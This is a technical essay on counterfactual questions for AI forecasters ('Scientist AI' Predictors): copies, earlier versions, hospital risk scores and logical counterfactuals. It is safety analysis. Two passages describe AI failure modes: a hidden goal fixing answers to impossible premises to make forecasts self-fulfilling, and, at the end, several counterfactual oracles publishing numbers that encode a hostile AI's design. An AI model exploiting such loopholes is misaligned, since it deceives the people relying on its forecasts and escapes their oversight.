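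Even when there is only one equilibrium, learners may not reach it. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies forecasters whose predictions push the outcome in the opposite direction, as in the blackout example. Under a mild condition on the data, there is one stable point, which also minimizes the forecasters' total error. Forecasters who adjust their models cautiously converge to it. But for any fixed speed of adjustment, there are cases where enough combined influence makes the forecasts chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to completely different paths. Adding forecasters can cause this, because each one in the model adds to the total influence.

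These theorems are about learners that keep refitting their models to data their predictions helped produce. A Scientist AI would do something like this only from one version to the next. Within a version, a good Predictor could work out how the public and the other copies would react, and go straight to an equilibrium. The two-copy problem would then arise with no history of retraining to favor one answer over the other.

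### When the leftover influence is small

The figures in the N-copy model depend on how people treat a silent copy. If they ignore it and average only the forecasts they can see, removing one of two copies leaves the mean at q, and the answer rises from 16.7 percent to 50 percent, the same as with no removal. Under this rule, single-instance removal has no effect when there is a second copy. Joint removal leaves no forecasts to average, so whoever asks the question has to specify what people do without any.

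The model also holds the copies' total influence fixed, as if they competed for one audience. If each copy instead has its own audience and adds 0.08 times its forecast to the chance of a run, ten copies again answer 35.7 percent, twelve answer 83 percent, and with thirteen the only consistent answer is that a run is certain.

Shared mistakes grow in the same way. If a flaw in the training data makes every copy overestimate by 2 points, a lone copy answers 12 percent instead of 10. With ten copies, each answers 42.9 percent instead of 35.7, because it correctly accounts for the effect of the others' inflated forecasts and then adds its own 2 points. Independent mistakes would mostly cancel in the average.

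The number of copies matters less than how much of the public's attention the other copies have. Suppose the newspaper has 90 percent of the influence and the radio station 10 percent, with a and b as before. Removing the newspaper's answer gives 11.5 percent, close to the 10 percent for joint removal. Removing the station's gives 18.3 percent. Removing a single instance can therefore work quite well for a dominant forecaster, but when a minor forecaster's answer is removed, the result mostly reflects the dominant one's effects.

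The other copies matter little if the public barely reacts to forecasts. With b = 0.05, the answer never exceeds 10.5 percent, even with a million copies. But b is hard to measure. Mahrous and Di Pietro note that estimating such quantities is a problem of causal inference, because a common shock can move one player's model and another player's data at once. A failing bank, for example, produces both alarming forecasts and withdrawals, so past records could make forecasts look more influential than they are. Some questions don't require measuring b. Rain in Montreal does not depend on the forecast, so b is zero, and the answer is the same whether one copy, all of them or none are removed.

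## Whether removing a single instance is coherent

The single-instance figures above all describe a world where the newspaper's answer is missing while the radio station's identical answer is on the air. The two outlets put the same query to the same version of the Predictor, so one might doubt that there could be such a world. The case against it has four premises:

1. The newspaper's instance and the station's instance compute the same function.
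2. They receive the same input.
3. In the imagined world, the newspaper's instance gives no output.
4. In that same world, the station's instance gives its usual output, say 8 percent.

A function has one value for each input. The first two premises therefore imply that the instances give the same output, and the last two imply that they don't. If the argument is sound, a question about removing a single instance is about an impossible world.

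### Deleted messages and changed functions

The argument depends on what "gives no output" means. Suppose two calculators add 7 and 5, and someone covers one of the displays. One user sees 12 and the other sees nothing, but 7 + 5 still has only one value. Likewise, the newspaper's instance can compute 8 percent and the figure can get lost on its way to the newsroom. If the third premise means only that the figure didn't arrive, it doesn't conflict with the other three. The premises contradict each other only if the third means that the function has no value when the newspaper asks and a value of 8 percent when the station does.

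In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 framework, a Predictor can't fail to answer, since only the deployed answer can be an abstention. But the Scaffold that decides whether to abstain is also code. If both outlets run the same Scaffold, with the same harm threshold and the same record of earlier releases, it will abstain for both or for neither, and supposing that it abstains for only one is again contradictory. The framework's harm check avoids this contradiction because an abstention on a query applies to everyone who asks it. If only the newspaper's answer is to be removed, it has to be deleted after the last code the outlets share, for example in the cable to the newsroom or at the printing press.

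A causal model of removing a single instance needs a separate variable for each delivery. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) discusses how a model can have too few variables. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, a model with variables only for the throws and the broken bottle can't represent whose rock broke it. It also needs variables for which rock hit. The paper also warns against using logically related variables. Nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so it is meaningless to set the first to true and the second to false. The deliveries to the two outlets can have separate variables because they aren't logically related in this way, although the two instances' computations are.

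Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, examine what happens when someone intervenes on related variables anyway. Their model contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a patient who gets heatstroke at 40°C, or 104°F. It is currently 35°C. If someone sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104 while the weather still keeps the Celsius variable at 35, no state satisfies the model. Every claim about the result is then vacuously true, including that the patient gets heatstroke and that the patient doesn't. They fix this by disconnecting the Celsius variable from the weather, so that it rises to 40 to match the Fahrenheit variable and the patient gets heatstroke.

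The same thing happens if two variables stand for what the two instances compute. Changing the newspaper's value while holding the station's at 8 percent leaves no possible world, so it is vacuously true both that the bank fails and that it survives. Disconnecting the station's value restores a solution but also changes the station's answer, so it changes the function's output everywhere instead of removing one instance.

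### Learning that an answer is missing

Even deleting a single message can imply that other copies' messages are missing, if the query treats the deletion as evidence. Suppose the newspaper's answer goes missing through an isolated fault with probability 0.001, and through a general outage, which silences every instance, with probability 0.002. Someone who learns that the answer is missing should give an outage a probability of 0.002/(0.001 + 0.002), or about 67 percent, so the station's answer is probably missing too. If the query instead sets the newspaper's answer to "missing" directly, this gives no evidence of an outage, and the station almost certainly still has its answer.

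In the linear model of the last section, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, intervening to remove one of two copies gives an answer of 16.7 percent. Conditioning on that copy's absence gives 11.5 percent, because the other copy is then present to influence depositors only a third of the time. With a hundred copies, intervening gives 48.1 percent and conditioning gives 13.6 percent.

Conditioning on an outage also brings in the outage's other effects, so the lower figures are not necessarily an improvement, even though they are closer to the 10 percent for a world with no forecasts. If the outage shut the cash machines and made a run 50 percent likely, the two-copy answer would be 42 percent, mostly because of the cash machines.

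An abstention is even more informative than a fault because it suggests that the Scaffold predicted harm from releasing the figure, which is a bad sign about the bank. The abstention also suggests that the station's Scaffold abstained for the same reason.

The 2025 design for a Scientist AI states the supposition as a condition in the query, so the query must be worded to rule out these inferences. One way is to name a cause unrelated to the bank, such as a random draw that deletes only the newspaper's copy. Conditioning then gives the same answer as intervening, as it does for a counterfactual oracle whose answers are erased at random.

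### Four ways to imagine it

In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Stuart Armstrong uses a murder trial to compare four kinds of counterfactual. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that the defendant, RM, took part in a street brawl, and the judge tells the jury to act as if the journalist hadn't said this. The four counterfactuals differ in what an obedient juror should then imagine.

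In the causal version, the juror sets the brawl to false and cuts it off from its causes. But the journalist and the judge still said what they said, and the most likely explanation may now be a conspiracy to frame RM, which would make him innocent. The judge surely didn't mean that. The problem arises because the juror removes the brawl but keeps the remarks it helped to cause. A newspaper that asks about a figure it hasn't printed yet has no such remarks to explain, because the figure's effects are all in the future, so it can delete its own copy and keep the station's. Removing a single copy is harder once the records contain reactions to an answer.

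Armstrong also objects that causal counterfactuals depend on how someone draws the arrows. Gang membership might have led RM to the brawl, or the brawl might have been his initiation. Copies raise the same difficulty. Suppose the newspaper prints at six and the station broadcasts at seven. In the right model, the shared program causes both figures. But a model in which the newspaper's figure causes the station's fits the ordinary records just as well, because the two always match. It also respects the order of time, as the 2026 framework requires. Under that model, deleting the newspaper's figure would change the station's too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity. Their framework does not handle logical constraints natively, so it cannot distinguish a model in which mass in kilograms causes mass in pounds from one in which the causation runs the other way.

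Isolated faults would help settle the direction, because in each one the station would still broadcast 8 percent after the newspaper had lost its copy. The framework's developers already suggest staging small opportunities for performative prediction and adding the results to the dataset. They could also create such faults there by deliberately deleting single answers.

In the evidential version, the juror conditions on there having been no brawl, without cutting any arrows, and so has to explain the brawl's causes as well. If RM has a gang tattoo and everyone in the gang took part, perhaps a mad tattooist has been marking people in their sleep. For the two copies, conditioning raises the outage problem again. If the query also mentions that the station received its answer, that rules out a general outage. Perhaps someone suppressed the newspaper's figure instead, and the obvious suspect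 is a bank with something to hide.

In the closest-world version, the juror can also revise the awkward observations, changing as little as possible, so that the journalist never mentioned a brawl and RM has no tattoo. This requires a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for later. Losing one message is a small change, so under most measures the station would presumably stay on the air. If different fates for identical instances added to the distance, the closest world might be one where both answers are missing, and the two-copy figure would then fall from 16.7 to 10 percent.

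Finally, a juror who watched the brawl in person would have to deny much of his own life. Armstrong suggests that he use the closest model held by a non-expert, and reason as a juror who had never met RM. A Predictor that has learned a lot about its own copies is in the same position. It could use the model of a bank analyst who has never heard of AI forecasters, in which neither copy exists and the chance of a run is 10 percent. But that model would also omit every other effect of AI forecasts on the economy.

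### Premises with probability zero

The 2025 design requires every query to have a single valid answer. The probability of y given x is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the definition. Training then doesn't favor any answer over another, so something else will determine the number. The worry is that a hidden goal could determine it, resulting in a self-fulfilling forecast without any loss of accuracy.

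Changing the function's value for one copy alone runs into this problem, and a real Predictor's output might not reveal it. The Predictor returns a number between 0 and 1 for any premise, and Bengio and colleagues do not assume that it can recognize every logical consequence of what it has learned, since deduction can require a lot of computation. If the two outlets ran differently written programs that computed the same function, then to detect the contradiction the Predictor would have to work out that the programs were equivalent.

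Deleting a message has a small but positive probability, 0.003 in the outage example, so a query that supposes the deletion has a well-defined answer. Careless wording can still make the supposed event impossible. For example, a query might suppose that nobody sees the figure while mentioning as background that the newspaper printed it. Supposing that no Scientist AI ever existed also conflicts with any dataset that records a Scientist AI's past answers.

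Very unlikely premises also cause problems in practice, because dividing by a tiny probability magnifies small errors. The 2025 design therefore allows a guardrail to reject premises below some minimum probability. One isolated fault might pass, but ten at once with no outage have a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A cutoff would probably reject that premise even though it isn't contradictory.

Interventions largely avoid the division. They replace the mechanism that produces an answer, so they make sense even for values that the Scaffold would never release. They still need a world that fits the altered model, and the thermometer example has no such world.

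A possible premise does not guarantee a unique answer either. In the two-copy bank run of the last section, deleting one answer was possible, but the copies could both be right by answering 0 or by answering 1. Bengio and colleagues hold that their Bayesian target has no such ambiguity, because the prior, the dataset and the query determine the posterior. In their view, fixed points matter only when the Scaffold chooses what to release. This is true of a posterior that treats the station's future answer as one more uncertain event, but the station runs the same Predictor. If the posterior gave even odds to the station announcing 0 or 1, and so put the chance of a run at 50 percent, the station's instance would also compute 50 percent. The posterior would then be wrong about the station, because it had expected an answer of 0 or 1.

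### Who knows that the answer is missing?

Saying that the other copies "answer as usual" leaves open whether anyone has heard about the deletion. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) uses causal games, which are causal models that include decision-makers, to distinguish precisely between interventions that people learn about before choosing a policy and those that happen afterward without their knowledge.

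Its example is a worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, who can go to university before applying to a firm. The firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. In one equilibrium, the worker never goes, and the firm hires applicants without degrees and rejects those with them. If someone secretly forces the worker to go, the firm's policy stays the same, and the worker's expected payoff is −1.5. If the firm knew about the compulsion, it could infer nothing about character from the degree, so it would hire the worker, and the expected payoff would be 3.5. The result depends on the information people have when they decide, rather than the order in which things happen.

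*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends this to interventions that only some people know about. For example, in its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who betray each other get two years each, and a lone betrayer goes free while the other gets five. A reform cuts the sentence for mutual cooperation from one year each to nothing, but only Alice hears of it. She now sees a reason to cooperate and does so half the time, while Bob still always betrays her, so their expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5. To calculate such effects, Mishra and colleagues first fix the policies of the people who don't know about the change, then make the change and let the others respond.

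The same method applies to the two forecasters. In the last section, every copy published its counterfactual answer. Suppose instead that the newspaper and the station normally publish the self-consistent forecast, which is 50 percent in the linear model, and that someone deletes the newspaper's forecast. The chance of a run then depends on who knows about the deletion.

| | Depositors don't know, and treat the blank as a forecast of zero | Depositors know, and ignore the blank |
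|---|---|---|
| Station keeps its usual forecast of 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Station's forecast allows for the deletion | 16.7% | 50% |

The station can't get the second row by putting its usual query to the same version, because the answer can't reflect a deletion that the query doesn't mention. Someone would have to add the deletion to the station's query, which would make it a different query with its own answer. Announcing the deletion early enough for it to appear in the training data wouldn't separate the two instances either, because the answer would change for both outlets. But depositors can find out about the deletion without any change to the Predictor, and this alone moves the figure from 30 to 50 percent, so a query that leaves out what they know is coherent but incomplete.

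### What a coherent answer is good for

It is coherent to delete one message, whether the query conditions on the deletion or intervenes to make it happen, but it is incoherent to give one function two values for the same input. Whether the coherent question is worth asking depends on who wants the answer. Armstrong concludes that the reason for supposing something can matter more than the thing supposed. His judge is a good example, because the judge wants a fair trial.

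An editor deciding whether to print the forecast should want single-instance removal, because the station will broadcast its figure regardless. If readers would treat the blank as reassurance, the editor learns that printing raises the chance of a run from 30 to 50 percent. The same query would mislead a bank supervisor who wants to know how sound the bank is. It would return 30 percent, or 50 if depositors knew about the deletion, even though the chance of a run without any forecasts is 10 percent.

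## Earlier versions whose answers are already part of history

A bank supervisor who wants to know how likely a run would be without any forecasts has to exclude forecasts from earlier versions of the Predictor as well as those from the newspaper and the radio station. Suppose that last March, last year's version announced a 30 percent chance of a run on the bank. Some large depositors then left, and the bank's share price fell. A credit union still uses that version.

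The supervisor could ask for either forward removal or rewriting history. Forward removal stops the old version's influence from now on. The credit union gets no more answers from it, but the depositors who left the bank last year are still gone. Rewriting history supposes that the old version never had any influence, in which case those depositors might still be with the bank.

For forward removal, the Predictor has to forecast how people will behave without the old version's future answers. To rewrite history, it also has to work out what the bank would be like today if the March forecast had never appeared. There are no records of such a bank. The current Predictor learned about the bank from balance sheets published since March, and all of them describe a bank already affected by the forecast.

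### What belongs to the past

In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 framework, a version's deployed answers cannot cause any record in that version's own dataset. Suppose the developers trained last year's version on 900 records, then added 100 more and trained this year's version on all 1,000. Last year's answers cannot have caused the first 900 records, but they may have caused some of the last 100, such as the fall in the share price. This year's answers cannot have caused any of the 1,000.

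The framework also divides variables into past and future, relative to a given dataset. The past includes the dataset's records and everything that could have caused them. The current version's answers always belong to the future, so intervening on them can change only future variables. If the developers later record effects of those answers in the next version's dataset, those effects belong to the next version's past.

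Bengio and colleagues do not say what this means for earlier versions, so this paragraph is an interpretation of their definitions. The March forecast is part of this year's past, like any other event that may have affected the bank. If the current version gives no prediction, the forecast still happened and the depositors still left. The credit union's software also keeps answering unless the query rules out the old version's answers too.

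Even then, the query could remove too much. If the credit union repeats the newspaper's question from last March word for word, the framework uses one variable for both the old answer and the new one, so setting it to an abstention would also delete the March forecast. Forward removal therefore needs a separate variable for each delivery, just as removing a single instance does.

The treatment of predecessors also affects how the framework measures harm. Its safety analysis compares deploying a guarded Predictor with having that version abstain on every query. Any lasting harm from earlier versions appears on both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't count against the new one. Suppose a run had a 10 percent chance before there were any forecasts, and each version permanently adds 0.4 to the log-odds. If the limit on each version's increase were 0.5, every version would pass, but after five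 versions the chance of a run would be 45 percent.

### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl, whose causal models the framework builds on, gave a standard method for working out what would have happened if the past had been different. One infers the background conditions from what actually happened, changes the variable in question, then recomputes everything that depends on it.

Suppose the bank's share price in dollars is

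price = 100 − 0.5F + U,

where F is the published forecast in percent (zero if there is none) and U stands for everything else that moves the price. In March the forecast was 30 and the price was 80.

1. **Infer the background.** Since 80 = 100 − 15 + U, U must have been −5.
2. **Change the variable.** Set F to zero and keep U at −5.
3. **Recompute.** The price would have been 95.

So the forecast took 15 dollars off the price, and other bad news took off 5.

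The order of the steps matters. Someone who skips the inference and assumes an average U of zero gets 100, which describes a typical bank instead of this one. Someone who removes the forecast first and then tries to explain the recorded price of 80 gets a U of −20, which makes the bank's other troubles look four times as bad as they were. The juror in Armstrong's murder trial made a similar mistake when he deleted the brawl but kept the remarks it had led to.

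A Predictor could make this mistake because it always conditions its posterior on the whole dataset, including the price of 80. That is harmless when the intervention is on the current version's answers, which caused none of the records, but the March forecast did cause some of them. The framework's causal models contain what Pearl's method needs, since each variable depends on its causes and on random noise, which serves as U. But Bengio and colleagues require training only on interventions, not on questions that require inferring the background from what happened and then changing one of the causes of what happened.

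The method also requires knowing how people responded to the forecast. The 0.5 in the formula means that each percentage point of forecast risk lowers the price by 50 cents. If the true figure is c dollars, the price without the forecast would have been 80 + 30c, which is 86 dollars if c is 0.2 and 104 if c is 0.8. Both values of c fit the March record perfectly, with a different U in each case, so we can't use the record to choose between them.

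Even a perfect experiment might not show whether a forecast caused a particular bank to fail. Suppose researchers publish alarming forecasts about randomly chosen banks, stay silent about the others, and find that half of each group fails. Forecasts might make no difference to any bank. Or they might cause panic at half the banks and prompt a timely rescue at the other half, so that each bank would fail either with a forecast or without one, but not both. A bank that failed after a forecast would have failed anyway in the first case, but would have survived without the forecast in the second. The experiment's results would be the same in both cases, so the Predictor's answer would depend on its prior. Forward removal doesn't have this problem, because without a forecast the next bank has a 50 percent chance of failing in either case.

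### A hospital score trained on its predecessor's effects

Health services already face a version of this problem. The SPARRA score (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month for about 80 percent of residents, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, a project page from some of the score's developers. Family doctors can look up their patients' scores and offer extra care to those at high risk.

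Liley, Bohner and colleagues built the fourth version while doctors were using the third (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). They trained it on the health records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. The records gave 12.8 million pairs of a person and a date, and in 9 percent of these the person had an emergency admission or died within the following year. The new version was somewhat more accurate. Among the 50,000 people it ranked as most at risk, about 4,000 more had one of these outcomes than among the 50,000 ranked highest by the old version.

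But the old version had been in use throughout those years. Suppose a patient has a 40 percent risk of admission under ordinary care. The old version predicts 40 percent, her doctor arranges extra check-ups, and her risk falls to 20 percent. A new version trained on many such patients will predict a 20 percent risk for people like her. If it replaces the old one, her doctor will see 20 percent and may cancel the check-ups, which would raise her risk back to 40 percent.

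The new version's 20 percent correctly answers one counterfactual question: what would happen if the new score had no influence and the old one stayed in use? But the developers wanted the risk under ordinary care, with no score available. Liley and colleagues note that they could not observe the health system without the old score, because it was so widely available to doctors.

Ideally, they write, a doctor would see the old score and act on it, then see the new score and act on that. Since this is impractical, they propose giving doctors whichever score is higher. The patient in the example would keep her score of 40 percent. This protects against underestimating risk but makes accuracy and calibration slightly worse. It still doesn't show what a patient's risk would be without any score, and someone whose risk really has fallen since the old version was built would keep an outdated high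 score. A fifth version would have the same problem, so by this reasoning doctors could never stop using the third. The Vallejos Group page describes the new version as soon replacing the old one and doesn't mention combining them.

### Keeping some people outside the system

A more direct solution is to collect some of the new data from people without a score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing a random group of patients, calculating no scores for them, and treating them according to the best practice available without a score. The developers then train the next version on this hold-out group alone. Using patients who had a score but received no extra treatment isn't enough, presumably because doctors had reasons for choosing whom to treat.

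Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that when responses to a score are complex and poorly recorded, only a hold-out group, whose care is not guided by the score, can reliably show what the risk would be without it. This is because many combinations of underlying risk and medical response produce the same observed admissions. Their assumptions include a risk that keeps drifting over time. Under these assumptions, the total harm from errors and missed care grows at least in proportion to the population if developers never update the score, or update it on data it has affected. With hold-out groups, the harm can grow as slowly as the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population a thousand times larger could have only about a hundred times the harm.

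The hold-out group has to be large enough to train a good model but no larger than necessary, because its members don't benefit from the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues studied the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a score covering about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated the best size for the group at 10,271 using one method and 13,313 using another, or roughly 3 percent of the pregnancies. These estimates are based partly on synthetic patient data.

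A hold-out group leaves thousands of pregnant women without a useful score, which seems hard to defend. The argument for it is that without such a group, everyone gets a worse score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that this argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. The score can also influence the care of the hold-out group, because doctors who have used it for years may learn which factors affect it and apply the same reasoning to patients without a score.

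The developers of a Scientist AI could pick a few banks at random and release no forecasts about them. Whole banks would be the natural units to hold out, since depositors at the same bank talk to one another. This method resembles the erasures of a counterfactual oracle, and it has the same weakness if different versions hold out different banks. If the current version releases no forecasts about a bank but the credit union's software still does, the developers can't learn from that bank what happens without forecasts.

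Hold-out groups also only provide evidence about forward removal. A patient who joins one this year may be healthier because her doctor acted on her score five years ago. Her records will show how she fares without a score from now on, but not how she would have fared if nobody had ever calculated one. This limitation matters more for a bank whose reputation depends on years of published forecasts than for pre-eclampsia, where each pregnancy gets a new score.

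### Learning the effect of forecasts from old records

If nobody set up hold-out groups in time, the developers have to learn the effect of past forecasts from existing records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang study when this is possible. Training a model to predict outcomes from each forecast and the facts it was based on often fails, because most predictors are deterministic, so the same facts always come with the same forecast.

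Suppose an index s summarizes a bank's warning signs, the old version always forecast withdrawals of 2s, and withdrawals always came to 3s. The warning signs may have caused all the withdrawals, or they may have caused withdrawals of s and the forecast another 2s. Without the forecast, the bank would have lost 3s in the first case and only s in the second. More records of the same kind won't help, since the forecast is 2s in all of them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, data gathered under a deterministic predictor cannot determine the effect of its predictions. A Predictor is deterministic by design, so its successors will have the same difficulty learning the effects of its answers.

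Randomness in the old forecasts would solve the problem. If the old version sometimes released a higher or lower figure by chance, banks with the same warning signs would have received different forecasts, and any systematic difference in withdrawals would be due to the forecasts. The data can then show the effect of any figure that the old version had some chance of releasing. To learn the effect of silence, the old version must also have sometimes stayed silent at random. A Scaffold that abstains only when it predicts harm does not meet this requirement, because it is silent only in the most dangerous cases.

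The forecast's effect can also be detected if the forecast depends on the facts in a more complicated way than the outcome would without it. Suppose withdrawals would rise in a straight line with s if there were no forecast, but the forecast includes an s² term. Any curve in the withdrawals must then come from the forecast. This inference requires knowing in advance that the direct relationship is a straight line and that the forecast's effect is added to it.

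It also tends to fail when the forecasts are good. Suppose the outcome is g(s) + b × forecast, where g(s) is what would happen with no forecast. The self-consistent forecast is g(s)/(1 − b), and the correct counterfactual forecast is g(s). Both are multiples of g(s), so neither has extra complexity to exploit. If an earlier version gave either forecast exactly, its successors could not learn its influence this way.

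Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show that the effect can be learned if predictions take only a few values, such as "safe" and "at risk". Two banks just on either side of the cut-off are almost identical but get different labels. If everything else changes smoothly, a sudden jump in withdrawals at the cut-off must come from the label. To apply the result to banks far from the cut-off, we again have to assume that the label's effect simply adds to everything else.

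This may be the most useful condition for a Scientist AI. Comparing cases just above and below the Scaffold's harm threshold would show what difference releasing an answer makes. SPARRA may allow a similar comparison. Its third version used a separate formula for people over 75, so patients just above and below that age might have had different scores despite similar health. The comparison would be informative only if nothing else about their care changed at that age.

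The researchers tested all three conditions on census data with simulated effects of predictions. Under each condition, a model that used the old predictions as an input did about as well under a new predictor as a model trained on the new predictor's own data. Even a little randomness in the old predictions was enough to get this result. But when none of the conditions held, the model made larger errors with the old predictions than without them.

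Their analysis assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, and that predictions don't change the facts used for later predictions. Bank runs violate the first assumption because depositors react to each other. Years of forecasts would violate the second because a bank's current balance sheet partly reflects what earlier versions published about it.

### When versions disagree

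Last year's version and this year's will sometimes give different figures for the same bank, which might seem to provide the variation that a single deterministic version lacks. Suppose similar banks had a 34 percent chance of a run when the old version published a forecast of 30 percent, and an 18 percent chance when the new version published a forecast of 10 percent. The forecasts differ by 20 points and the chances of a run by 16, so each point of forecast adds 0.8 points of risk. At that rate, the chance of a run would be 10 percent if the forecast were zero.

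That comparison works only if the reasons for using one version or the other are unrelated to the outcome. If the newspaper switched versions in January, anything else that changed then could explain the difference. If cautious outlets kept the old version and ambitious ones upgraded, their readers may differ too.

It can also be unclear why the versions disagree. A new version may give a lower figure because it has better information about the bank, or because it learned from records in which people had already acted on the old version's warning. Checking accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. Liley and colleagues found that where the two SPARRA scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, the new one was better calibrated. But they checked it against outcomes from years when doctors were using the old score, so the new score would have looked better calibrated under either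 explanation.

Disagreement between versions becomes much more useful if someone randomizes which version answers. A newspaper could toss a coin for each bank to decide which version's figure to print. Over many banks, the difference in outcomes would measure the effect of printing one figure instead of the other. It wouldn't measure the effect of printing nothing, because depositors may not treat a blank as a forecast of zero. To measure that, the newspaper would have to leave some banks out at random, and the credit union would have to leave out the same ones.

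## Changing what the algorithm outputs everywhere

Each version of a Predictor computes only one answer to a given query, even if a coin toss decides which version answers. If the newspaper and the radio station use the same version, imagining a different result for the newspaper means imagining it for the station too. Decision theorists use the term "logical counterfactual" for the supposition that a fixed computation gives an output other than its real one, wherever anyone runs it. They developed the idea for agents whose copies face the same choice they do.

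### Two calculators and a pair of twins

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Suppose you know the exact physical state of each calculator but haven't done the multiplication. According to a standard causal graph, you already know everything that could link the two displays, so you should learn nothing about one by reading the other. Yet if the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you can be sure the one on Venus will too. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs an extra node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

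In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between a function and the systems that compute it. This relation is stronger than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would not change the color of the one in Tokyo. Subjunctive dependence also doesn't require an ordinary causal link between the systems, because humans and aliens with no shared history could build calculators that agree on every sum.

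This matters for choices in the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. They know that they reason in the same way, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

An agent who follows causal decision theory asks what her own physical act would cause. She gives her twin some probability p of cooperating and holds it fixed, since nothing she does can affect her twin's choice. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000p and defecting is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so she defects whatever p is. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

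Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had done. She cooperates because, if she learned that she had cooperated, she could conclude that her twin had too. The same rule serves her badly if smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. She then refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although refusing does nothing to protect her.

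Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, has her ask which output of her decision function would turn out best. Her twin computes the same function, so an output of "defect" would mean that both defect. She therefore cooperates. She also smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute her decision function. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, draw the twin case as a graph with one node for the algorithm:

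```
                    ┌──> agent's choice ──┐
decision function ──┤                     ├──> payoff
                    └──> twin's choice ───┘
```

A causal intervention sets only the agent's choice, while a functional intervention sets the output of the algorithm that the agent and its twin share, and so sets both choices. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes functional decision theory as causal decision theory with two changes: the agent picks a decision rule instead of an act, and causation is logical instead of physical.

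Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists think the agent should defect. Wolfgang Schwarz, who rejects functional decision theory, notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that on the standard view it is sometimes better to be irrational. If so, the cooperators' million dollars doesn't prove they chose rationally. But both sides can agree that the twins' choices will match, and that fact carries over to forecasts. Each theory's way of supposing an act corresponds to a way of supposing that the newspaper's figure is missing.

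| Supposition | The twin | The newspaper's figure is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the act (evidential) | Probably does the same | The station is probably silent too, perhaps because of an outage that also shut the cash machines |
| Set the physical act (causal) | Does what she would have done anyway | The station still broadcasts its figure |
| Set the function's output (functional) | Does the same | The station is silent, and the cash machines still work |

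### Silencing every copy of a Predictor

For a Predictor, the node on the left is the number that the program computes for the bank query. Its arrows lead to the newspaper, the station and everyone else who runs the same program on that query. If the program is supposed to output nothing, or "null", none of them gives a forecast. If they are the only forecasters, the answers are the same as under joint removal: 10 percent in the linear model (with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, as before) and 0 in the two-copy bank run.

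Bengio and colleagues' variable for a deployed answer also covers both outlets, but a logical counterfactual goes further and changes computations whose results nobody releases. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the agent to leave a second box containing $1,000. An agent using functional decision theory imagines the prediction changing along with its own choice, because the predictor in effect has a copy of the agent in her mind. *Decision theory*, a post about Pearl's causal models, describes a single node for the computation that produces both the agent's decision and any accurate prediction of it. By the same reasoning, a trader who privately simulates the Predictor to guess tomorrow's headline would also get a blank answer.

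A counterfactual with a null output has to specify which inputs produce that output. An agent using functional decision theory can intervene on her decision function's output for one input or on the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the second option. If the program's output is null only for the bank query, the program still answers paraphrases of that query. If its output is null for every query, the counterfactual also changes the past by removing the answers the program gave last week.

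The counterfactual also depends on which program is assumed to be null. Only the Scaffold can abstain, by outputting a value that Bengio and colleagues call "noprediction". Assuming that the Scaffold's program outputs this value makes every outlet with the same Scaffold abstain, but it doesn't affect a company that uses the same Predictor in a different Scaffold. Assuming that the Predictor is null affects that company too, but then someone has to specify what each Scaffold does with an empty input.

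### From one oracle to many

In an online discussion of counterfactual oracles, one participant proposed using logical counterfactuals to deal with oracles that aren't copies of each other. The problem can arise when one oracle predicts stock prices and another predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. Suppose both publish numbers that encode the design of the same hostile AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, the stock oracle's numbers still bring that AI into existence, and the AI then controls farming so that the crop yields encode its design too. The crop oracle has therefore correctly predicted what would happen without it, and the stock oracle's prediction is correct for the same reason. Neither oracle is optimizing for anything or reasoning about the other as a partner.

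The proposed remedy is for each oracle to suppose that its own algorithm outputs null. The other oracle is then alone in the imagined world and can behave like a single counterfactual oracle, which the commenter takes to be safe. The argument extends by induction to any number of oracles. If a world with one oracle is safe, then an oracle in a world of two predicts a safe world when it supposes that its algorithm outputs null, so a world of two is also safe.

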